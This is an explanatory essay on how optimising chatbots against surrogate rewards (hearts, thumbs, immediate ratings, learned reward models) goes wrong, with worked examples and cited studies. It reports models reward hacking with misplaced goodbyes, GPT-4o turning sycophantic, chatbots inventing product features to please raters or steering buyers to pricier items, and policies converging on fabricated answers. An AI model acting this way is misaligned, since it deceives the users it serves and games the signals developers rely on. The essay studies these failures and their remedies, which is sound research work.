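Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses these hearts as a reward in a method called RLUF. The researchers chose hearts because their meaning is clear, Meta has enough of them, and they correlate with retention, defined as using the chatbot again 8 to 14 days after the first day. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds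 of returning were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

This link is weaker than it sounds. If 30% of new users return, 8% higher odds correspond to 31.6% returning. A difference of 10 percentage points is also a hundred times the average rate of hearts. The analysis adjusted for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it can't show that more lovable answers cause people to return, because people who already like the chatbot would leave more hearts and return more often.

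Each user saw only one answer, so Han and colleagues had no pairs to compare. They trained a reward model on a million messages to estimate the probability that a message gets a heart. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scores the one with the heart higher 85% of the time. In a side experiment with public data, a model trained on single ratings was only about 3% less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on pairs.

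Han and colleagues then tested whether the model could predict how users would receive a new version of the chatbot. They scored ten past versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. Nobody had trained those versions directly to get hearts, though, so the result shows how well the score predicts that change when no policy is maximising the score.

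Next they trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The reward for each version gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score, both from reward models trained on annotators' comparisons. The versions differed only in the weight on predicted hearts.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
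| Hearts in live test | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Each version answered about a million prompts from users, so the 28% rise means about 1,280 hearts instead of 1,000. The predicted-heart score rose by 18% and 33%, both within the margins of error of the real increases, so the reward model still predicted hearts reasonably well after a policy had trained on it. The losses were in qualities that hearts don't measure. Han and colleagues describe the fall in helpfulness as 16% for the highest weight, but the zero point of such a score is arbitrary. The Bradley–Terry formula gives a better idea of the size of the fall, because it converts the gap of 0.25 into annotators preferring the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

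The version with the highest weight also showed obvious reward hacking. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The policy learned to use endings like "Bye! Sending Love!" even when the user wasn't leaving. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and did so again after each further message. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

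The goodbyes account for little of the increase in hearts. If "bye" doubles a message's chance of getting a heart, raising its use from 0.72% to 2.8% of messages would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which was the most visible change. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. A misplaced goodbye is clearly a fault, but it is harder to tell whether extra warmth helps users or only pleases them. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and Han and colleagues judged it useful only for tone and style.

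Meta could try to reward retention directly, but Han and colleagues warn that such long-term signals can be much harder to model. One message among many barely affects whether someone returns next week, so we learn almost nothing about the message from knowing that the person returned. Hearts give much clearer feedback on a message but are only weakly linked to retention. In the live test, the share of messages that received a heart rose from 0.100% to 0.128%. Even if the whole link between hearts and retention were causal, that increase would raise the odds of returning by only about 0.02%.

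Meta's later work on AI characters relies less on users' reactions. Nie and colleagues trained models to predict several reactions, including hearts, thumbs and whether the user replies within ten minutes. They found the data noisy even after extensive filtering, so they made annotators' comparisons the main source of reward. They used predicted thumbs up and predicted replies only to help choose examples for the chatbot to imitate.

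Of the eight versions that Meta then released, seven increased engagement in seven-day live tests. The clearest failure was the twelfth version, which lowered engagement even though a reward model trained on user conversations gave its replies the higher score more than 70% of the time. That version also used far more emoji, and Nie and colleagues reduced emoji use in later versions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

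OpenAI had a more public failure with users' reactions when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them without good reason. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

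The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It notes that users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. Thumbs data can still be useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

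Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the users' response. Those user tests rely partly on thumbs up and thumbs down, the same kind of reaction that the new reward used. A policy that has learned to please people in the moment will score better on a test that measures whether it does.

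OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment of one event. OpenAI released several changes together, including some to how ChatGPT uses its memory of past conversations, and gives no figure for how much the thumbs data contributed. Meta's three versions are better evidence that rewarding reactions changes a model's behaviour, because only the weight on hearts differed between them. After the episode, OpenAI said it would block a release over problems such as sycophancy or deception even when user tests look good.

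### Showing raters the outcome

If raters have to guess what will happen, a developer could show them the outcome before they rate. Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and exposing people to bad advice to see what happens can be unethical. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, which simulates the outcome instead. A language model acts as a world model, predicting what would happen after the user's decision, and the rater sees this prediction before giving feedback.

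Their theory compares two estimates of a user's utility U, the discounted sum of what the user gains after the conversation:

foresight value = average of U under the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = average of U under the world model's beliefs

Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's listing for one set doesn't give its resolution. Of such sets, 30% have 8K. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1 to the customer, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chatbot claims that the set has 8K, the customer becomes 95% sure of it and buys. The foresight value is then 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, but the hindsight value is 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer buys nothing, and both values are 0. Training on foresight therefore rewards the unsupported claim over the honest answer, and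 training on hindsight does the reverse.

This works only if the chatbot's claims don't influence the world model directly. If the world model's prompt included the claim about 8K, it might simulate a happy customer watching an 8K television. Liang and colleagues therefore keep the conversation out of the prompt, so the chatbot's words can affect the simulated outcome only through what the customer decides to do. They argue that the chatbot then has no incentive to mislead, even if the world model is inaccurate, because nothing the chatbot says can change the world model's errors.

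That argument doesn't cover every way to exploit the simulation. If the world model wrongly assumed that all expensive televisions have 8K, a chatbot could still earn good ratings by steering customers towards expensive ones. The experiments left little room for such errors, because a fixed table of product features determined whether a purchase met the customer's need.

Raters also have to see far enough ahead. With hindsight of N steps, Liang and colleagues prove that the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

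γ^(N+1)·(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99 per day, the largest possible difference is 100. After 60 days of hindsight the estimate could still be off by 54, and after a year by 2.5. A few days are enough for a television, whose buyer soon learns its resolution, but not for advice about a career.

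### What happened to customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that advised people on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In each case the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three options. The customer couldn't see the features, had one requirement that the choice must meet, and sometimes also wanted the lowest price. The measure of true utility was

- 0 if the customer chose nothing
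- −1 if the choice didn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

If the cheapest 8K television costs $1,438, a customer who buys another 8K set for $1,860 gets 0.77.

The table shows the shopping results for a Llama-2 chatbot with 7 billion parameters. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and raters during training and also served as the world model. Ratings run from −1 to 1. PPO trains the policy using a reward model, while direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on the comparisons, with no separate reward model.

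| Training | When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Right after the conversation | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| DPO | Right after the conversation | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |

With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought a product without the feature they needed. The chatbot had learned to claim features that products didn't have. Immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility in the restaurant and course settings. Training on simulated outcomes raised utility substantially in both settings.

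Hindsight still helped when the world model was weak. PPO reached a utility of 0.12 when the 7-billion-parameter model simulated the outcomes itself, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated them.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to each try one of two shopping chatbots based on Llama-3-8B. One chatbot was trained on immediate ratings and the other on simulated outcomes. Each person decided whether to buy a product and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep the product.

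| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Second rating | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

A developer who had only the first ratings would have seen no real difference between the two chatbots. People's first ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate ratings had no detectable correlation with how well they had done, while the correlation was significant for the other chatbot, presumably because what it told people was more often true.

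This experiment is the strongest evidence in the paper, because real people gave the ratings and their choices could be checked against the product table. But participants could not check a claim before buying, which made deception easy, and they were shopping for imaginary products to meet requirements the researchers gave them. Both chatbots were also based on a small model from 2024. The results show that immediate ratings can teach a model to mislead people, but not how often this happens in products where users can look things up.

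Training depended on simulated raters, which were checked against people only to a limited extent. In ten scenarios, about 30 people each chose the better of two chatbots, and the simulated rater agreed with the majority every time. Ten matches out of ten are consistent with a true agreement rate as low as about 70%, and a majority vote doesn't show how much people differed. The simulated customers' decisions matched people's 95% of the time.

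The chatbot could also exploit hindsight feedback, because in the main version of the method raters learn about the product the customer bought but not about the alternatives. One chatbot trained this way was asked for a dishwasher with adjustable racks and recommended a $950 model as the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had them. The customer got a dishwasher that worked as promised and never learned about the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues also tested "oracle" hindsight, which tells raters about the alternatives too, but a real customer rarely learns what the other choice would have been like.

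### Well-being and turn-by-turn rewards

People now ask chatbots about their relationships and long-term goals, where the outcome may take months to appear and a good choice can't be looked up in a product table. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers can't serve these users well by rewarding each reply. Effects on well-being are delayed and hard to observe at scale, so training relies on signals available after every turn, such as approval or engagement. Their example is someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic partner's ambiguous behaviour. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply the first time, but repeating it for weeks can keep the person from facing the situation. A rater who sees one turn at a time would have no reason to mark the reply down.

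One proposal is for companies to offer an optional mode trained for long-term well-being, using one or more of three kinds of reward. The cheapest kind scores each reply for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone consider another person's point of view. The next cheapest uses a model trained to predict how a conversation will turn out from its first part, which amounts to a critic for well-being. The most expensive kind is based on asking people later how things went and comparing whole conversations by their answers.

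The first two are also surrogates, and someone has to check them against what later happens to users. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that potential-based shaping can spread a distant reward over earlier turns but can't specify what that reward should be. They also address the objection that following people's lives for weeks is noisy and invades privacy. They answer that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that engagement measures already affect people's lives without anyone checking the results. The paper is an argument and doesn't test its proposal.

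In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested one part of the idea, which is to give a reply credit for effects that appear later in the conversation. Their policy offers emotional support to a simulated user whose unmet needs are represented by a point in three dimensions. The point is at the origin when every need has been met. After each reply, a judge model updates the point, and the reward is the reduction in its distance from the origin. If a reply moves the user from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 0, 0), the distance falls from 5 to 3 and the reward is 2. Half of a reply's advantage comes from this immediate reward. The other half comes from the discounted sum of the current and later rewards, compared with other conversations at the same turn.

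With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this mixture scored 84.2 on a test of emotional support, averaged over three training runs. A method that used only the immediate rewards scored 78.3, and GRPO, which gave each conversation a single grade, scored 73.6. The untrained model scored 68.9. The mixture did best when later effects had between 50% and 70% of the weight.

Replacing the judge used in training with either of two other language models changed the scores by less than 3 points, so the gain probably doesn't depend on one judge's quirks. All three could still be wrong in the same way about what helps a distressed person. No real users took part, and the conversations lasted at most 30 turns. The experiment therefore supports assigning credit across a conversation, but it can't show whether training on the same rewards would leave anyone better off weeks later.

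## Where does a learned predictor stop being reliable?

Developers usually test a reward model on examples similar to its training data, such as answers from the policy they are about to improve. A good result means that the model's errors on those answers are small on average. After training, the policy may often give answers that were rare in the test. Errors on rare answers barely affect the average, so a reward model can do well on the test and still be badly wrong about the answers that the new policy gives most often.

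### Measuring coverage

Suppose a chatbot gives three kinds of answer to a question.

| Answer | Share of the starting policy's answers | Reward model's score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | 9% | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Fabricated | 1% | 1 | 0 |

The reward model is right about 99% of the answers and off by 1 on the rest, so its mean squared error is 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. But a policy that maximises the score will give only fabricated answers, and on those the squared error is 1.

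Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, describe this kind of shift with a coverage coefficient. For a starting policy π₀ and a new policy π, it is

C = Σ π(y)·[π(y)/π₀(y)]

with the sum running over the possible answers y. The ratio in brackets is how many times more likely an answer has become, and C is the average of that ratio over the new policy's answers. An unchanged policy has a coefficient of 1. A policy that gives only good answers has 1/0.09, or about 11, and one that gives only fabricated answers has 100. Despite the name, a high coefficient means poor coverage.

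If ε² is the mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, the average error on the new policy's answers is at most √(C·ε²). For the policy that only fabricates, this limit is √(100 × 0.01) = 1, which equals its actual average error. For the policy that gives only good answers, the limit is 0.33 but the actual error is 0, so the coefficient C can be used to bound the error but not to estimate it.

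The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much more slowly, reaching only 4.6 for a complete switch to fabricated answers.

### Why no method escapes the worst case

One might hope to avoid the problem by using the reward model more cleverly. Huang and colleagues prove that this can't always work. Take any method of choosing answers, and any C from 16 up to the largest value the starting policy allows. There is then a task on which the reward model's mean squared error is at most ε², but some policy with a coefficient of at most C beats the method by at least

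¼·√(C·ε²)

With a squared error of 0.01, the loss is at least 0.1 when C is 16 and at least 0.5 when C is 400.

A case with two answers shows why. Suppose the starting policy gives a rare answer once in 400 times and a common one otherwise, and the reward model scores both 0. The common answer's true value is 0, but the rare one's is either 2 or −2. The mean squared error is 4/400 = 0.01 in both cases, and the scores are identical, so a method can't tell the cases apart however much it samples or computes. A method that gives the rare answer with probability p loses 2(1 − p) in the first case and 2p in the second, and at least one of these losses is always 1 or more. The general proof similarly shows that a method loses by staying close to the starting policy when the rare answers are good, and by moving far from it when they are bad.

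The example works only if the reward scale allows errors of 2 points. If rewards ran only from 0 to 1, an answer this rare could add at most 0.0025 to the mean squared error.

Real tasks can be much easier than this, because their errors aren't chosen to defeat the method. A reward model may score a rare answer correctly because it resembles common ones. It may also score rare answers too low, in which case a policy that maximises the score avoids them. Huang and colleagues plotted scores for one school mathematics problem, and the best of their four reward models gave its highest score to a correct answer, so drawing more answers could only help. They acknowledge that their assumptions may sometimes be too pessimistic.

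### Choosing the best of many answers

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. No answer becomes more than N times as likely as it was under the policy, so the coverage coefficient is at most N. A larger N raises the chance of drawing a good answer, but also of drawing one that the reward model badly overrates.

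Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with any policy whose coefficient is C. With rewards between 0 and 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short by at most about

C/N + √(N·ε²)

With C at 16 and a squared error of 0.0001, this bound on the loss is 0.39 for 50 samples, 0.22 for 200 and 0.71 for 5,000. The researchers construct tasks on which the loss really does grow with √N, so the rise isn't just a weakness of the proof. The best N depends on C and ε, which a developer rarely knows and which differ from prompt to prompt. Even with the best N, the worst-case loss shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so making ε 1,000 times smaller reduces it by a factor of 100, while the lower bound falls by a factor of 1,000.

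Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, applies pessimism, which means lowering a predicted reward where the predictor has little data. It aims for the policy that maximises the average score minus (β/2)·(C − 1), which is

π(y) = π₀(y)·max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β)

where r̂ is the reward model's score, β sets the strength of the penalty, and λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The method draws N answers to estimate λ, then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to (r̂ − λ)/β, or never if that is negative. It returns the first answer it accepts. An answer's probability rises in proportion to how far its score exceeds λ. Under a KL penalty it would rise exponentially with the score, which favours rare, overrated answers more strongly.

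For the chatbot with three kinds of answer, the results are as follows.

| Method | Ordinary | Good | Fabricated | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.52 |
| Best of 20 | 12% | 70% | 18% | 0.62 |
| Best of 500 | 0% | 1% | 99% | 0.01 |
| Pessimism, β = 0.05 | 32% | 57% | 10% | 0.62 |

Best-of-20 does as well as pessimism here, but drawing more answers makes best-of-N much worse and doesn't change the pessimistic policy. Pessimism still needs a suitable β, because with β at 0.001 it would also give only fabricated answers. With the right β, its worst-case loss matches the lower bound up to a constant factor.

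The researchers tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions, with up to 8,192 answers per question. The table shows how much each method changed Mistral-7B's accuracy relative to a single answer, with their smallest and largest reward models.

| Test | Reward model | Best of 8,192 | Pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Smallest | −12% | +4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Largest | +64% | +53% |
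| Harder mathematics (MATH) | Smallest | −20% | +10% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH) | Largest | +102% | +91% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from a poor reward model but lost some of the benefit of a good one. The comparison favours pessimism, because the researchers picked the best β for it and fixed N at 8,192 for the other method. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally.

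### Critics trained on a fixed dataset

Critics have the same problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the learner has a fixed set of past episodes and can't collect more. For each recorded step, the usual training target is

r + γ·Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action that the new policy would take in the next state. The dataset shows what happened after the old policy's actions, so it may contain nothing about this one. The critic still outputs a number for it, and that number can be far off. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this extrapolation error.

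Their clearest experiment used a simulated hopping robot. One agent controlled the robot and learned from the results. A second agent used the same algorithm and learned from the same data, but never controlled the robot. The second did much worse in every trial, and its predicted returns were unstable. In another test, an agent given a million steps of expert behaviour failed to learn the task. Its critic overrated actions that the expert never took, so the agent soon began choosing them.

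When the first agent's critic overrated an action, the agent tried it, and the worse-than-predicted result corrected the critic. An offline learner can't try the action, so it never gets the result that would correct its prediction.

Bootstrapping then spreads the error to states where the data are plentiful. Suppose state A appears in the data a thousand times and always leads to state B. At B, the critic predicts a return of 10 for an action nobody has tried, when the real return is 1. If the new policy would take that action and γ is 0.99, the prediction for A becomes 9.9, and more data about A won't fix it. In general,

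error at this step = local error + γ × (average error at the next step)

With a discount factor of 0.99, local errors of 0.1 in the same direction at every step can add up to 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. Errors tend to be in the same direction because a policy that picks the action with the highest prediction tends to pick actions whose values are overestimated.

Fujimoto and colleagues restrict the policy to actions that resemble those in the data. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) proposes a looser rule that allows any action the old policy took, even rarely. Giving the relevant examples more weight in training is not enough because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out, it can't supply examples of actions that are missing from the data.

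### Conservative Q-learning

The first widely used way to lower the predictions themselves was conservative Q-learning. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a term to the critic's usual squared error:

α·(average Q over the policy's actions − average Q over the actions in the data)

Minimising this term lowers the predictions for actions that the policy favours and raises them for actions in the data. If the policy's actions match those in the data, the two averages cancel.

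Leaving aside sampling noise, Kumar and colleagues prove that the predicted value of a state falls below its true value by at least α·(C − 1), plus the discounted sum of the same penalty at later states. C is the coverage coefficient for the actions in a given state. If the new policy always takes one particular action, the penalty is α when the old policy took that action half the time (C = 2), and 99α when the old policy took it once in a hundred times (C = 100). InferenceTimePessimism also penalises C − 1, but it chooses among finished answers and has no critic.

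Kumar and colleagues report final returns often two to five times those of earlier methods. With real data, α must be large enough to outweigh sampling noise, but a larger dataset allows a smaller α.

The method performs worse when most of the data are poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested it on mixtures of expert and random behaviour from two simulated robots, and performance fell as the random share rose. This is likely because the expert's actions become rare, so the penalty discourages the policy from copying them.

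### Why long horizons make coverage worse

A small change in the policy at each step can become a very large change over an episode. Suppose the old policy chooses evenly between two buttons, and the new one presses the first button 60% of the time. At a single step, C is 0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04, close to 1, its value when the policies are identical. The coefficients multiply across steps, so if every step is like this, C for the whole episode is about 50 after 100 steps and about 330 million after 500.

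This makes it hard to predict from old episodes how the new policy will perform. The standard correction, importance sampling, gives each old episode a weight equal to

ρ = [π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_H|s_H)/π₀(a_H|s_H)]

The weighted average of the returns is correct on average, but *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) notes that the variance of the weights may grow exponentially with the horizon. With the two buttons and 500 steps, a typical episode has a weight of about 0.00004, although the weights average 1 in theory. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on extremely rare episodes, which the dataset probably doesn't contain. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) proves that, under mild assumptions, the estimate almost surely shrinks towards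 zero as the horizon grows.

The missing episodes can also make the variance of the weights look smaller than it is. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an estimate of this variance from 100,000 simulated episodes. The estimate was lower for 64 steps than for 32, which is impossible for the true variance, because the episodes that contribute most of the variance were too rare to appear in the simulation.

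*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) avoids the long product by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. Like Jia and colleagues' result about learning from final scores, this method works only when different episodes pass through the same states, so it doesn't help with language models.

Long horizons cause trouble even when the data cover the task well. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) gave four standard offline methods up to a billion steps of simulated robot data, about a thousand times the usual amount. They removed goals that would need unfamiliar behaviour and checked that the same kind of data was enough for versions of the tasks with fewer objects. All four methods still failed completely at the hardest of the four tasks, moving eight cubes. Larger networks helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem.

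The researchers blame errors that build up as each prediction learns from the next. They tested this with a simulated combination lock, where the agent must learn a long sequence of correct choices and any mistake sends it back to the start. As the sequence grew from 256 to 4,096 steps, a critic that learned from the next prediction got worse faster than one that waited for 64 rewards before using a prediction. Waiting for several rewards also helped on the robot tasks.

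*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that shortening the horizon can discard information that no algorithm can recover. For example, an agent that learns only from 64-step segments can't learn to use a door code it saw 200 steps earlier.

### Tests on answers from newer policies

Recent tests show that a reward model's accuracy depends heavily on which policy wrote the answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) scored 113 reward models on a benchmark, then used each to pick the best of 16 answers to questions from other tests. The benchmark scores predicted the models' results on this second task well, with a correlation of 0.87.

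A reward model's benchmark score predicted the results of PPO training much less well than those of best-of-16 sampling. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy had different starting points, even if the reward model had a top benchmark score. This happened even when both starting points came from the same Llama base model. Training the reward model on different prompts also hurt performance. One plausible explanation is that best-of-16 sampling can make an answer at most 16 times as likely, while PPO has no such limit and can take the policy much further from familiar answers.

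*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that a reward model can become inaccurate as the policy changes, even with unlimited training data from the starting policy. No reward model can represent human preferences exactly, so training finds the best approximation for the answers in the data. That approximation can be poor for the answers a later policy gives, just as the straight line that best fits one end of a curve usually fits the other end badly.

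One proposal is to retrain the reward model partway through policy training, giving more weight to comparisons between answers that the current policy is likely to give. This needs no new labels. On a summarising task judged by a larger reward model instead of humans, a small Pythia model's win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with the new method.

It isn't clear how much of that gain comes from the reweighting, because the method also measures the KL penalty from a more recent policy, which lets the policy move further. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. The raw weights vary enormously because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power 0.001 to keep them usable, which also makes them nearly equal. A comparison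 that has become a million times as likely then counts at most 1.4% more than one whose probability hasn't changed.

A reward model can also learn to rely on a difference that is absent from the responses it later compares. In an experiment from *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), a reward model learned to prefer human captions for images to captions written by the policy. It had learned to recognise human writing, which didn't help on a benchmark where models had written both responses. It chose the better response only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. A version that learned to prefer the policy's own captions to corrupted copies scored 69%.

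Reward models don't always fail as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 100 steps, using a judge's estimated probability that an answer is correct as the reward, and checked all 25,600 answers in each run against an answer key. The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy did not learn to inflate it. The runs were short and the model was small, and longer training could move the policy further from the answers on which the judge was accurate.

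An answer key made that check possible, but a developer without one can still look for warning signs. In their survey of reward models, Liu and colleagues recommend tracking how the scores change during training, how often different checkers disagree, and which answers get unusually high scores but do poorly on independent checks. They also advise testing the policy with something other than the reward model that trained it.

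## What happens to true performance as a policy is optimised harder against a surrogate?

The highest of several estimates is usually too high, even when the estimates are correct on average. Suppose a streaming service estimates the quality of ten new shows that are equally good, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then the one with the largest error, which averages 1.54. With 100 shows the largest error averages 2.51, and with 10,000 it averages 3.85. This average grows roughly as √(2·ln n), where n is the number of shows, so a wider search produces a bigger overestimate, but the growth slows as n increases.

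The service loses nothing by choosing this show, since the others are no better. It is only wrong about how good the show is. If the shows do differ, a high estimate is evidence both of high quality and of a large error. When quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions, a show whose estimate is m above average has an expected true advantage of

m · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

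If the true values and the surrogate's errors have equal variances, half of the apparent advantage is real. A wider search still finds better shows on average, so errors of this kind make progress smaller than it looks, but they cannot by themselves make true performance fall while the surrogate rises.

### Four versions of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it to control what happens. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, all of which can affect a surrogate for a later outcome.

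Regressional Goodhart is the overestimate that comes from selecting on a noisy measure, as when the service picks the show that looks best. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but a forecaster who knows how large the errors usually are can correct for it by moving each estimate towards the average. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, treats it as the easiest kind of Goodhart problem to overcome.

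In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes the measure outside the range in which anyone has observed its link to the goal. Suppose a gardener's past tomato plants gave more fruit in August if they had more leaves in June. If she tries many feeds and keeps the one that produces the leafiest plants, she may end up using far too much nitrogen, which grows leaves at the expense of fruit. She could not have learned this from her records, because none of her earlier plants had received so much nitrogen.

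Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because goodbyes and hearts both tend to come at the end of a conversation, but saying goodbye halfway through doesn't make the conversation better.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with its own aims. If a video platform promotes whatever people watch most in the first week, creators will make videos that do well in the first week, whether or not viewers keep their subscriptions. A trained policy can also be that other party if it can influence the people or programs that score it.

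### Measuring the rise and fall

To see when the true reward starts to fall, researchers have to keep measuring it during optimisation, which takes a very large number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They optimised a policy against each proxy and treated the gold model's score as the true reward.

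The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-N sampling: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The constants α and β differ between the two methods. A higher α makes R rise faster at first, and a higher β makes it start to fall sooner.

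If scores follow a normal distribution, the average score can rise at most in proportion to the square root of the divergence, because raising it by m standard deviations takes a divergence of at least m²/2.

For best-of-N sampling, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, values chosen only for illustration, the formula gives these results:

| Answers drawn (N) | KL divergence | d | Gain in true reward |
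|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.0 | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. The peak is broad, so drawing anywhere from 16 to 1,000 answers gives about 90% or more of the maximum gain. Similarly, Huang and colleagues' bound on the loss from best-of-N sampling falls and then rises as N grows.

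Losing the whole gain would take 24 million answers per question, which nobody is likely to draw. Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further by training for longer. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, d, grew in proportion to training time. In their formula for reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaks, whatever the constants. If both patterns hold, training for about 2.7 times as long as it takes to reach the peak will erase the whole gain.

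The gold score also took far more divergence to rise, and to fall, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-N sampling. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting either score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of against divergence, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data with N up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for N up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a lower β. In the example above, halving β moves the peak from a divergence of 4 to 16 and doubles the maximum gain.

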